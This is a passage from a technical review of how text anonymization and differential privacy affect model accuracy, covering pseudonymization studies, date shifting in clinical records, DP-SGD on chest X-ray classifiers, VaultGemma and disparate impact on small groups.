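The best-known comparison outside medicine is *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data*, by Yermilov, Raheja and Chernodub (2023). They anonymized 286,817 news articles for training a model to write summaries, and 25,000 film reviews for training one to tell praise from criticism. They used either spaCy or FLAIR to find the names of people, organizations and places, then replaced them with numbered tags such as PERSON_1 or with real names of a similar kind from Wikidata, a public database. They also had two OpenAI language models find and replace the names.

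ROUGE-1 measures how many words a model's summary shares with one written by a person:

| Training text | Summaries (ROUGE-1) | Film reviews (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.8 | 88.4 |
| Numbered tags, spaCy | 41.6 | 87.7 |
| Numbered tags, FLAIR | 39.1 | 87.9 |
| Substitute names, spaCy | 41.9 | 88.1 |
| Substitute names, FLAIR | 40.3 | 88.1 |
| Substitute names, language models | 38.6 | 88.2 |

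Substitutes did better than tags with both programs and on both tasks, but most of the gaps are under half a point, and Yermilov and colleagues report no repeated runs. Scores on film reviews barely fell, because words like "dull" matter more there than actors' names. Scores on summaries fell more because summaries have to include who did what.

The choice of program mattered more than the choice between tags and substitutes. In a separate test, the spaCy version left 27% of the names unchanged and the FLAIR version left 10%. FLAIR protected people better but changed more of the text, which Yermilov and colleagues think explains its lower summarization scores. Similarly, the pedestrians that DeepPrivacy2 missed in images remained useful training examples.

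*Evaluating the Impact of Text De-Identification on Downstream NLP Tasks* (Lothritz, Lebichot and colleagues, 2023) compared six ways of hiding people's names on nine tasks with two models, BERT and ERNIE. Replacing names with random ones ranked best overall for both models, but by small margins. Hiding names lowered scores only slightly. On fraudulent emails, BERT scored at least 0.994 under every method, the same as with the original names.

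Substitutes should do better than tags if a model will later read real names, because they teach it what names look like, while tags won't appear in use. Substitutes also keep sentences grammatical. In Lothritz and colleagues' study, deleting names lowered BERT's score on judging whether a sentence is acceptable English from 0.555 to 0.443, while giving each person a consistent random name lowered it only to 0.532.

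*Closing the Gap* (2020), a study of clinical text, argues for replacing each identifying detail with a tag that gives its type, such as name or date. These tags make the text more uniform than substitute names do, and they give the model more information than a blank would.

Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, tested the two options during pretraining. They used about two million notes from MIMIC-III, the public hospital collection that Sarkar and colleagues also used. Its curators had replaced identifying details with tags, which make up about 6% of the text. Landes and colleagues made a second copy with the tags replaced by realistic details, such as surnames drawn according to how common they are in the United States census. They continued pretraining four encoder models (which, like BERT, read text instead of writing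 it) on each copy.

They then adapted all eight models to find identifying details in a separate set of 1,304 medical records. The scores are F1, averaged over types of detail:

| Model | Pretrained with tags | Pretrained with substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, base | 97.7 | 97.5 |
| RoBERTa, large | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, base | 96.9 | 97.2 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, large | 97.7 | 98.0 |

Substitutes helped the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa but slightly hurt the large RoBERTa model. The difference for the base RoBERTa model was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected substitutes to work better than tags for every model, because a model can learn the tags themselves. They confirmed that this happens by hiding the word after "Dr." in a note. The model pretrained on tags predicted an asterisk, which is a piece of a tag, while the model pretrained on substitutes predicted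 "Jones".

Learning the tags evidently did little harm once the model was adapted to records with realistic names. But the model was a tool for finding identifiers, and Landes and colleagues did not test a diagnostic task.

### How replacement goes wrong

Inconsistent replacement can make one person look like several. If software changes "Anna" to "Maria" in one sentence and to "Julia" in the next, a drug mentioned in the first and bruises mentioned in the second appear to belong to different patients. Lothritz and colleagues compared consistent random names with a new random name at every mention. Models scored higher with consistent names in only nine of 18 comparisons, so consistency seems to matter little for sorting emails or judging single sentences.

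Keeping mentions of the same person or place linked matters more when a model has to follow several people through a long text. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, using a set of reasoning puzzles called MuSR. A typical puzzle mentions people, places and other details 67 times, but only about nine of them are different. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 0.70 when each different detail had its own numbered tag, 0.58 when the tags gave only the category and 0.52 when every detail became the same blank. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because the researchers could turn numbered tags in an answer back into the original names but could not do so with blanks. They also changed only the prompts, not the training data, so the figures show how much a model needs the links between mentions,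 not how well it would learn without them.

Software can also break the links between people. In a medical exam question about infertility, Deußer and colleagues' tool replaced "his wife" with "Azalea Kahler", a name with no stated relationship to the patient. Landes and colleagues replaced dates with random ones between 2010 and 2022 and ages with random ones between 1 and 110, so a patient could leave hospital before arriving or have dementia at age six. They suspect that the quality of the substitutes held back some of their models.

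The most direct danger to a medical model is that anonymization software removes a medical term because it looks like a name. Alzheimer's disease and the Gleason score for prostate cancer are both named after doctors. Landes and colleagues' model pretrained on tags labelled "Gleason" as a person. Their model pretrained on substitutes handled "Gleason" correctly but labelled TSH, thyroid-stimulating hormone, as a place. An anonymization tool built on that model might replace the name of a patient's thyroid test with the name of a town.

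How often this happens depends on the software. Vakili and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which de-identification affected only 1% of clinical terms. They also cite evidence that training the software to catch more identifiers eventually harms clinical models, because the software then removes more ordinary words. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* tested nine systems on 3,650 records from a British hospital group and found that the smaller language models often removed too much or made things up. The errors can be severe. In the exam question about infertility, the tool replaced three of the four possible answers, all types of protein, with product tags. All five models that Deußer and colleagues tested scored three to seven points lower on medical questions after anonymization.

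These tools are still far from perfect. On *RedactionBench* (2026), a set of 200 documents, the best systems scored 0.71 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed details and unnecessary removals. The tools may also miss names from some groups more often than names from others.

### What date shifting hides

MIMIC-III uses date shifting as well as tags. According to *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, the curators moved all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, to between 2100 and 2200. They kept the time of day, the day of the week and roughly the season. A model can therefore still learn that a patient's blood pressure dropped three hours after a drug, or that flu is more common in winter.

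Because each patient's dates are shifted by a different amount, nobody can tell which patients came first or which were in hospital at the same time. *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* points out that researchers therefore can't study how a queue of patients on a busy day affects care.

Shifting dates also makes it harder to test models fairly. Treatments and record-keeping change over the years, so a fair test trains a model on earlier patients and tests it on later ones. When dates are shifted, researchers usually split patients at random instead. *Rethinking clinical prediction* (2018) notes that a model may then learn from newer practice than it is tested on, and found that this made predictions of death in intensive care look better than they were. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) obtained the true years of care under a special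 agreement and found that ignoring time consistently led to overestimates of how well models predicted deaths and lengths of stay.

Randomly shifted dates can hide the fact that a model has become unsafe. In *AI Gone Astray* (2022), Yang, Karstens and colleagues rebuilt commercial systems that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Over a decade, one system's AUROC fell from 72.9% to 52.5%, which is close to guessing. A hospital that sees only shifted dates could miss such a decline entirely. It could instead ask for the real year of each stay and keep the exact dates hidden.

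### Drug reactions, outbreaks and abuse

Some safety tasks depend on details that anonymization changes. A model that looks for adverse drug events, meaning harm caused by a medicine, must determine whether the symptoms came after the drug and how soon. Masking the dates removes that interval, while shifting all of a patient's dates by the same amount preserves it. *Quantifying the effects of pseudonymisation on epidemiological research reliability* describes a scheme that shifts the dates of each hospital stay separately. This preserves the length of each stay, but a reaction during a second stay could end up dated before the prescription from the first.

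The measured effects on this task are hard to interpret. Vakili and colleagues trained models on 21,725 discharge summaries to tell whether a drug had caused the diagnosis. F1 was 0.186 with unaltered data and 0.188 to 0.205 with pseudonymized data. Pseudonymization did no visible harm, but the score on unaltered data was already so low that it had little room to fall. The 5.1% drop reported by Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues was in finding mentions of drugs, doses and side effects. Neither experiment tested whether a model could still learn which events follow which drugs.

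Outbreak detection depends on place as well as time. Suppose 12 people from one town fall ill in the same week after drinking from the same well. If software gives each of them a random town, the cluster disappears. If it also moves each patient's dates by a different amount, the cases spread over months or years. The Swedish software makes smaller changes. It replaces most places with others in the same county and moves dates by one or two weeks. A model trained on its output might still detect a county-wide flu wave but would probably miss the outbreak from the well.

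*Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record*, a 2010 review, lists seasonal patterns, city names and clinic names among the information that de-identified records commonly lose. A health agency could instead count cases by town and week from the original records and share the counts, though it would have to withhold very small ones to protect patients' privacy.

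Detecting abuse or suicide risk often depends on relationships. A note that "her stepfather Daniel collected her early again" could worry a social worker. Masking only "Daniel" would keep the warning, but replacing "her stepfather Daniel" with "[NAME]" would remove it. A model can't learn that a patient's crisis came on the anniversary of a brother's death if anonymization removes the mention of the brother or the date. No published study appears to have measured how masking or pseudonymizing training data affects suicide-risk detection.

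*Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) warns that disguising a writer's style and context may remove signals that content moderators and safety monitors need. *Tau-Eval* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this from hate speech detection, using a detector trained on original posts and tested on redacted ones. The detector's F1 was 83.0 on the originals and 80.0 after Presidio, a standard tool, removed identifying details. When eight language models were used instead of Presidio, F1 fell to between 41.6 and 57.5. Guessing would score 50.

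Loiseau and colleagues suggest that the language models avoided repeating the hateful language because their developers had trained them not to. If so, the rewriting caused the damage, not the loss of names. A moderation team using such a model to clean its training posts would get mild sentences labelled as hate speech. Presidio kept the hate speech recognizable, but it found only about 66% of the identifying details in the privacy test, while the language models found at least 95%.

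### Personal information in pretraining data

Large language models learn from web text, which contains millions of email addresses and phone numbers. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested whether models repeat them. They took 483 real examples from the Pile, a public training set, and gave models trained on it the text just before each one. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6% of the examples exactly, including almost 20% of the email addresses. The smallest model they tested, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7%.

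They recommend that developers filter pretraining data aggressively, which they say most have neglected. Those who do filter usually search for patterns of characters, because software that takes context into account is too slow for such large datasets. Pattern matching makes many mistakes. For example, 2147483647, the largest number that a common type of computer variable can hold, looks like a Dallas phone number. Subramani and colleagues' patterns flagged 1.28 million ordinary phone numbers in the Pile, but they estimate that only about 278,000 were real.

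Deleting everything the patterns flagged would damage some code and technical text. But together the patterns flagged about 26 million strings in 383 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly one string per 15,000 tokens. Removing so little probably has almost no effect on what a model can do. No published study appears to have tested this by training the same large language model with and without the personal information.

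The nearest evidence comes from the Swedish BERT models. The model pretrained on 2.8 billion words of pseudonymized notes never did significantly worse than the one pretrained on the unaltered notes, and it did better on some tasks. But both models had already learned general Swedish from ordinary text with real names, so the comparison covers only the last stage of pretraining.

Removing every name from web text would be a much bigger change, because a model learns who discovered a drug, which company recalled it and where an accident happened from sentences that contain those names. Models also rely on such details when they answer questions. When Deußer and colleagues replaced names and other details in documents that GPT-4o mini had to consult, its score fell from 0.80 to 0.32. Averaged over all 11 benchmarks, the strongest model lost 6.9 points and the weakest lost 2.3. A developer who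 wants to protect private people without losing public facts would need software that can tell a patient from a politician, which pattern matching can't do.

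## How much accuracy does differential privacy cost?

Differential privacy limits how much a patient's whole record, including the diagnosis, can affect the trained model, whereas masking a name protects the patient only from people who would have recognized it. With a privacy budget of ε, including the record can make any training result an attacker might look for at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small allowance δ. Suppose an attacker checks whether a hospital's classifier is unusually confident about one patient's chest X-ray. If 2% of classifiers trained without that X-ray would be that confident, then at ε = 1 at most 5.4% of those trained with it would be (plus δ). High confidence is therefore only weak evidence that the patient was in the training data.

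In the journal version of their review, *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2026), Mohammadi and colleagues explain that the privacy budgets of separate computations on the same data add up. If a hospital trains one model at ε = 1 and then another on the same patients at ε = 1, those patients have the weaker guarantee of ε = 2. Running a finished model on new X-rays doesn't add to the total, because it doesn't use the training records again.

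### One training step

In ordinary training, software repeatedly takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each of the network's weights to reduce the error. An unusual patient's data can produce a very large gradient and change the weights a lot. DP-SGD limits how much each example can change the weights, then adds noise to hide the remaining influence.

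Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, used this method to train chest X-ray classifiers with 49.5 million weights. Each step worked like this:

1. The software drew a random batch. Every X-ray in the training set had the same small chance of inclusion, and the average batch had about 128.
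2. It computed a separate gradient for each X-ray.
3. It measured the length of each gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, and shrank any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. With C = 4, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to 40% of its size and a gradient of length 3 stays the same.
4. It added the clipped gradients together.
5. It added a random number to each of the 49.5 million entries in the sum. These numbers came from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ × C, where σ sets the strength of the noise.
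6. It divided the result by the expected batch size and used it to update the weights.

As a formula, the noisy gradient is

g̃ = (1/L) · [ Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + N(0, σ²C²I) ]

where gᵢ is the gradient of X-ray i, ‖gᵢ‖ is its length, L is the expected batch size and N stands for the Gaussian noise. No single X-ray can change the sum by more than C, so noise in proportion to C is enough to hide any one of them. Computing the gradients separately is slow, and each pass through the data took about twice as long as in ordinary training.

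The noise can be much larger than the sum of the gradients it is added to. If σ were 1, the noise across the 49.5 million weights would have a length of about 28,000, while 128 clipped gradients can add up to a length of at most 512. The network can still learn because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and mostly cancels out over many steps, while the gradients keep pointing in similar directions.

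### Why the cost varies

A smaller ε requires more noise. For a single noisy computation, halving ε doubles the noise. Training takes thousands of steps, and the privacy loss grows roughly with the square root of their number, so taking four times as many steps roughly doubles the privacy loss. A developer who wants a small ε must therefore add more noise to each step or take fewer steps.

Differential privacy reduces accuracy more on small datasets because each record enters the batches more often. In the smallest of the five datasets in Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' study, with 12,000 training X-rays, each X-ray had a 1 in 93 chance of being used in any given training step. In the largest, with 137,902, the chance was about 1 in 1,077. An attacker finds it harder to detect a patient whose data is used in fewer steps, so the larger dataset needs less noise for the same privacy guarantee.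 A larger dataset also allows larger batches, which spread the same noise over more examples.

McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, found that extra computing power sometimes barely reduces a model's error unless the developer also has more data or a looser privacy budget. They trained language models of various sizes at 18 noise levels, then predicted the best use of a fixed amount of computing power.

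The loss of accuracy also depends on how much the network still has to learn. A network that starts from random weights must learn to recognize edges, ribs and lungs from noisy updates before it can recognize pneumonia. A pretrained network already has most of these features, so it needs smaller changes and less noise accumulates during training. Pretraining on other people's data uses none of the privacy budget for the hospital's own patients.

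### Five starting points for a chest X-ray classifier

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured how much the starting point matters, using 591,884 X-rays from five collections in Vietnam, the United States, Spain and Germany. The classifier had to recognize collapsed lung tissue, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, pneumonia, and X-rays with no finding.

They started from five sets of weights. One was random. Another came from training on ImageNet's labelled photographs. A third, DINOv3, came from about 1.7 billion web images without labels, a method known as self-supervised learning. They made the last two sets themselves by pretraining on 153,255 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston hospital's collection, once normally and once with DP-SGD. They then trained a classifier from each starting point on each collection, without privacy and at four budgets, which made 125 runs in all. The table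 gives AUROC on real test X-rays, averaged over the five collections:

| Starting weights | No privacy | ε ≤ 9 | ε ≤ 6 | ε ≤ 3 | ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.9 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 52.4 | 52.1 |
| ImageNet | 84.6 | 72.6 | 72.0 | 70.1 | 66.8 |
| DINOv3 | 85.7 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 74.2 | 73.2 |
| Chest X-rays | 87.1 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 82.1 |
| Chest X-rays, pretrained privately | 84.4 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 77.5 | 77.2 |

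Training with differential privacy at ε ≤ 1 lowered AUROC by 5.1 points with the ordinary chest X-ray weights, 12.5 points with DINOv3 and 17.8 points with ImageNet. Without privacy, the three are within 2.5 points of each other, so a team that chose its weights by non-private accuracy could easily overlook the difference. At ε ≤ 1, pretraining on about 153,000 X-rays worked much better than pretraining on 1.7 billion web images.

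The network that started from random weights did little better than guessing at every privacy budget. It also did badly without privacy, probably because the researchers used the same low learning rate (the size of each update) as for the pretrained networks. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a network could learn from scratch with settings chosen for that.

With the chest X-ray weights, the loosest privacy budget (ε = 9) lowers accuracy by 4.1 points. Tightening it to ε = 1 lowers accuracy by only one more point, although e^ε falls from about 8,100 to 2.7. A hospital with suitable weights therefore has little reason to settle for ε = 9. With ImageNet weights, the same tightening lowers accuracy by nearly six points.

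This pattern suggests that noise causes only part of the loss. Clipping distorts the gradients at every privacy budget, and the researchers flipped and rotated the training images only in the runs without privacy. In the private runs, they also halved the learning rate for the two sets of chest X-ray weights, so the starting weights may not explain the whole advantage. They trained each configuration only once, but the gaps between starting points at ε ≤ 1 are probably too large to be due to chance.

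Performance fell most on the small dataset. With ImageNet weights, AUROC at ε ≤ 1 fell from 88.5 to 59.4 on the 12,000 Vietnamese X-rays and from 88.2 to 73.2 on the German collection, the largest. With the chest X-ray weights, the Vietnamese score fell only from 94.3 to 90.5. Good starting weights matter most to the hospitals with the fewest patients, which are also the least able to produce them.

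### Missed findings

AUROC doesn't show how many sick patients a clinic would miss. For that, the researchers reported sensitivity, the share of real cases that the classifier finds, and specificity, the share of other X-rays that it correctly leaves unflagged. Subtracting each from 100% gives the miss rate and the false alarm rate:

| Starting weights | Missed, no privacy | Missed, ε ≤ 1 | False alarms, no privacy | False alarms, ε ≤ 1 |
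|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21.3% | 33.4% | 24.5% | 40.9% |
| DINOv3 | 22.4% | 27.1% | 22.3% | 36.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 19.0% | 22.1% | 21.9% | 27.9% |
| Chest X-rays, pretrained privately | 22.9% | 24.3% | 23.9% | 34.1% |

For every 1,000 cases, differential privacy added about 31 misses with the ordinary chest X-ray weights and 121 with ImageNet weights. The DINOv3 classifier had 47 more misses, and its false-alarm rate rose by 14 points. The researchers chose each cut-off to maximize sensitivity plus specificity, so the lost accuracy could appear as more misses, more false alarms or both. If a clinic raised the DINOv3 cut-off until false alarms returned to their old level, the classifier would miss many more patients.

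These averages include the "no finding" label, where a miss means the classifier failed to recognize a normal X-ray. That is much less dangerous than overlooking pneumonia. The miss rate for disease alone could be higher or lower than the table suggests. Before using such a classifier, a hospital should check its performance on each disease separately. It should also check performance across patient groups and at other hospitals, where the loss of accuracy can differ from the average.

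### Reducing the loss

Training fewer weights can reduce the loss in accuracy, because DP-SGD adds noise to every weight being trained. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the pretrained network and trains small matrices added to it. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tried it on the Vietnamese collection and one of the American ones, starting from the ordinary chest X-ray weights. They trained 2.2 million weights instead of 49.5 million, which removed most of the noise. At ε ≤ 1, the loss in AUROC fell from 3.8 to 1.8 points on the Vietnamese X-rays and from 5.5 to 2.5 on the American ones.

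LoRA helped classifiers that started from ImageNet weights even more, by ten points on average, but the best of them still did worse than a fully retrained classifier that started from chest X-ray weights. LoRA therefore did not fully make up for poor starting weights.

Another remedy is to choose the pretraining data more carefully. In *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026) used part of the private data to learn how heavily to weight each public dataset. They pretrained on the weighted mixture, then used the rest of the private data for the final training. Each private record was used either to learn the weights or in the final training, not both, so the two privacy budgets did not have to be added together, but this left fewer records for the final training.

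The method was tested on an American X-ray collection, with two other chest X-ray collections as the outside sources. It raised the AUROC by up to 3.7 points compared with giving every source equal weight. It would be less useful to a hospital whose disease appears in none of the outside sources, because no mixture of them would be a good match.

### When the pretraining images are patients' data too

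A weakness of the 5.1-point figure is that the network was pretrained on 153,255 MIMIC-CXR X-rays of patients in Boston, while the privacy guarantee covers only patients of the hospital that later adapted it. Anyone who wants MIMIC-CXR must sign an agreement not to share it, although researchers often call such pretraining data public.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues therefore repeated the pretraining with DP-SGD, which gave each Boston X-ray a privacy guarantee of ε = 7.93. At ε ≤ 1 in the later training, the resulting classifiers averaged 77.2, 4.9 points below those pretrained normally but 4.0 above DINOv3 and 10.4 above ImageNet. The lead over DINOv3 shrank at looser privacy budgets, and DINOv3 was slightly ahead on the German collection at ε ≤ 6 and ε ≤ 9.

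With both stages private, AUROC is 9.9 points lower than with neither (77.2 against 87.1). That is a fairer estimate of the accuracy lost when everyone's X-rays are protected, and it is about twice the headline figure. The best option that uses no patients' data for pretraining, DINOv3, scores 73.2. Private pretraining on medical images is therefore worth doing, but it needs a large set of X-rays, which a single hospital can rarely collect. A research group could do the pretraining once and release the weights for many hospitals.

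Even these figures depend on pretraining data that closely matched the task. The Boston X-rays had labels for the same five findings, so the network could already classify them before it trained on the new hospital's patients. In seven of the 100 private runs, the model performed best after the first pass through the data, and all seven had started from chest X-ray weights. For a disease without a large labelled collection, the accuracy loss would probably be closer to the loss with DINOv3.

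The guarantee also covers each X-ray, not each patient. One of the American collections has 157,878 X-rays from 57,872 patients, or nearly three per patient. For a patient with three X-rays, ε = 1 per X-ray gives only about the protection of ε = 3 for the patient, so the multiplier e^ε rises from 2.7 to 20. Protecting whole patients would require clipping the gradients from all of a patient's X-rays together, which means more noise or fewer useful gradients. The researchers did not test this, so protecting patients at ε = 1 probably reduces accuracy more than they measured.

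### Other medical data

Chest X-rays are a relatively easy case because large collections exist and the images look alike. Mohammadi and colleagues' review of 74 medical studies covers a wider range. It concludes that models usually remain clinically useful near ε = 10 but often lose substantial accuracy near ε = 1, especially with small or varied datasets. These are some of the results it collects:

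| Data | Measure | No privacy | Strict budget | Looser budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT | AUROC | 99.7 | 92.0 (ε = 0.5) | 99.3 (ε = 8) |
| Chest X-rays | AUROC | 89.7 | 84.0 (ε = 0.5) | 87.4 (ε = 7.9) |
| Brain MRI | Accuracy | 90.1 | 81.6 (ε = 1) | 90.0 (ε = 10) |
| Speech recordings | Accuracy | 99.1 | 88.3 (ε = 0.9) | 95.3 (ε = 7.5) |
| Time series | Accuracy | 88.5 | 75.3 (ε = 2) | 78.2 (ε = 10) |
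| Skin photographs | Accuracy | 69.1 | 43 (ε = 3) | 61.2 (ε = 10) |
| Tables of data | AUROC | 98 | 70 (ε = 1) | 92 (ε = 10) |

In the table, models trained on brain MRI, abdominal CT and chest X-rays lost the least accuracy at the looser privacy budgets. Models trained on skin photographs, speech, microscope images of tissue and sensor data lost more. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the larger losses to smaller datasets, more variation between inputs and harder tasks. The rows come from separate studies with different networks and test sets, so the table is more reliable for measuring the loss within each row than for comparing kinds of data.

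When a model scores close to 100, a small drop in its score can mean several times as many errors. In the speech study, which classified recordings of people with and without speech disorders, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 95.3% at ε = 7.5, so the error rate rose about fivefold, from 0.9% to 4.7%. For abdominal CT at ε = 0.5, the chance of ranking a healthy patient above a sick one rose from 0.3% to 8%.

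The review's dividing line between ε = 10 and ε = 1 is therefore only a rough guide. A second brain MRI study lost ten points of accuracy at ε = 5.6, well within the range where accuracy was supposed to be safe. In a study of tissue images, accuracy was 81% at ε = 2.9 and 78% at ε = 10. A looser budget should not lower accuracy, so the difference may come from chance or from other training settings. Such results are hard to explain because few studies tried several budgets and many left out details such as δ.

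*Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (2024) describes the choice of privacy budget as a matter of policy. Researchers can tell a hospital how many more findings a classifier will miss at ε = 1 than at ε = 8, but the hospital and its patients have to decide whether to accept the extra misses.

### Language models

Language models are trained on far more data than any hospital has, which should reduce the accuracy lost to privacy. The main test so far is VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Researchers were still using VaultGemma as their privately pretrained model in November 2026, for example in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026).

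Google chose to protect the pretraining data because private fine-tuning does not erase what a model memorized earlier. A model pretrained without differential privacy can therefore still reveal personal information from the web. The same reasoning applies to the Boston X-rays.

Google trained VaultGemma with very large batches to reduce the effect of the noise. Each update averaged the gradients of about 518,000 sequences, compared with 128 X-rays in the chest study. One VaultGemma batch held nearly as many examples as all five X-ray collections together. Hospitals don't have enough patients to copy this approach.

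Large batches also use computing power that could otherwise train a larger model. McKenna and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, the best private model is typically at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. This helps explain why VaultGemma is small by current standards.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested how often it gets facts wrong. They gave VaultGemma and other models the titles of Wikipedia articles, had them write the articles, and used software to split the results into single claims and check each one against the real article. The table combines their results with scores from Google's report. Gemma 3 1B is an ordinary Google model of the same size, and GPT-2 is a slightly larger OpenAI model from 2019:

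| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct claims, articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Correct claims, articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier. The largest gap is in trivia, where VaultGemma answered fewer than a third as many questions correctly as Gemma 3. On science articles it did no better than GPT-2, although the articles were written after GPT-2's release and were probably in VaultGemma's training data.

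Differential privacy may not explain the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and different training data. Ramesh and colleagues therefore included Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters. It scored 50.3 on science articles and 49.4 on AI articles, so most of the gap remains.

Private fine-tuning loses less accuracy, but it can still remove much of the benefit of the training. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an older open model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They picked most of these at random, but 355 covered science and AI topics and were too new to have been in the model's original training data. On AI topics, 32.9% of the model's claims were correct before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. After private fine-tuning, 33.8% were correct at ε = 16 and 31.6%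 at ε = 8. At the stricter budget of ε = 8, the model seems to have learned nothing useful about these topics.

Five computer science graduate students checked a sample of the AI-written articles by hand. Among the better articles, they found that the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's at ε = 16. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads a model's predictions over more possible next words, which makes a wrong word more likely. In a medical model, this could mean confident false statements instead of gaps.

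Perplexity, the usual measure of language models, can miss an increase in false claims. It measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. On many science topics, the privately trained GPT-J had lower perplexity than the ordinary version but made more false claims. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports that when GPT-2 was privately trained on clinical notes, its perplexity rose from 26.6 at ε = 6.37 to 33.1 at the stricter ε = 0.22. The model got worse at predicting clinical text, but these figures don't measure how often it would state a wrong dose.

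Rare facts are the hardest to learn privately, because differential privacy hides facts that appear in only one record. Ramesh and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and varying how often each appeared. Without differential privacy, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 13 or lower, it failed to learn even facts that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all.

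The experiment was small, with five facts at each frequency, and the thresholds depend on batch size and dataset size. VaultGemma learned many facts at ε ≤ 2 because it was trained on trillions of tokens in huge batches. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes has neither. If only a dozen of its patients have had a dangerous reaction to a combination of drugs, a model trained with a strict privacy budget is unlikely to learn about it from their notes. The hospital would do better to put the warning in a drug database that the software checks.

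## Does differential privacy cost minority groups more?

DP-SGD makes rare facts hard to learn, and it can also make a model less accurate for groups with few training examples. If a hospital has few X-rays of patients over 90, a privately trained classifier may lose far more accuracy on them than it does on average. Researchers have often measured such losses in small groups, but they have also found large groups that lost more accuracy than small ones.

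### Faces, tweets and animals

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, first showed the effect in deep neural networks. They trained a classifier to tell men from women, with and without DP-SGD, on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. DP-SGD lowered accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. The test set had 5,000 images in the same proportions, so only about 83 showed darker-skinned people, too few to measure the gap precisely.

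A second test classified people's age from 60,000 faces and scored 72 combinations of age, gender and skin colour separately. The private model tended to be less accurate on the smaller combinations. Those with the lowest accuracy without privacy lost the most accuracy, a pattern the researchers call "the poor become poorer".

They found similar gaps in text. They trained models to tell positive tweets from negative ones, using 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. At ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99, the private models learned the Standard American English tweets almost perfectly but did much worse than the non-private model on the African-American English tweets. To speed up training, the researchers had added an emoji that revealed both the sentiment and the dialect to about 90% of the tweets. The test shows that DP-SGD can reduce accuracy more for a small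 group, but it doesn't measure how large the gap would be in a real classifier.

On photographs of animals and plants, a differentially private model (ε = 4.67) almost matched the ordinary one on large classes but did significantly worse on small ones. The largest class, birds, had 20,574 images and the smallest, ray-finned fish, had 1,119. Reptiles were also scarce, but both models recognized them well, so class size alone did not determine the loss of accuracy.

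### Why a rare digit suffers

To find the cause, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. Without privacy, the network recognized 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, it recognized 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s. A rare disease in a dataset of mostly common ones would be in a similar position to the 8s.

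Each training step used 256 of the 54,649 images, so an average batch had about 2.3 images of an 8 and 28 of a 2. About one batch in ten had no 8s.

An example's gradient is long when the network is badly wrong about it, and the network is wrong more often about digits it has rarely seen. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient had a length of 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for the common digits. In a batch, the gradient lengths added up to about 28 for the 8s (2.3 examples × 12) and at most 84 for the 2s (28 examples × 3). The 2s therefore had only about three times as much effect on the weights as the 8s, although there were twelve times as many of them.

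Clipping removes this compensation. With a clipping limit of 1, the combined gradient has a size of at most 2.3 for the 8s and 28 for the 2s, so the ratio rises from about three to one back to twelve to one.

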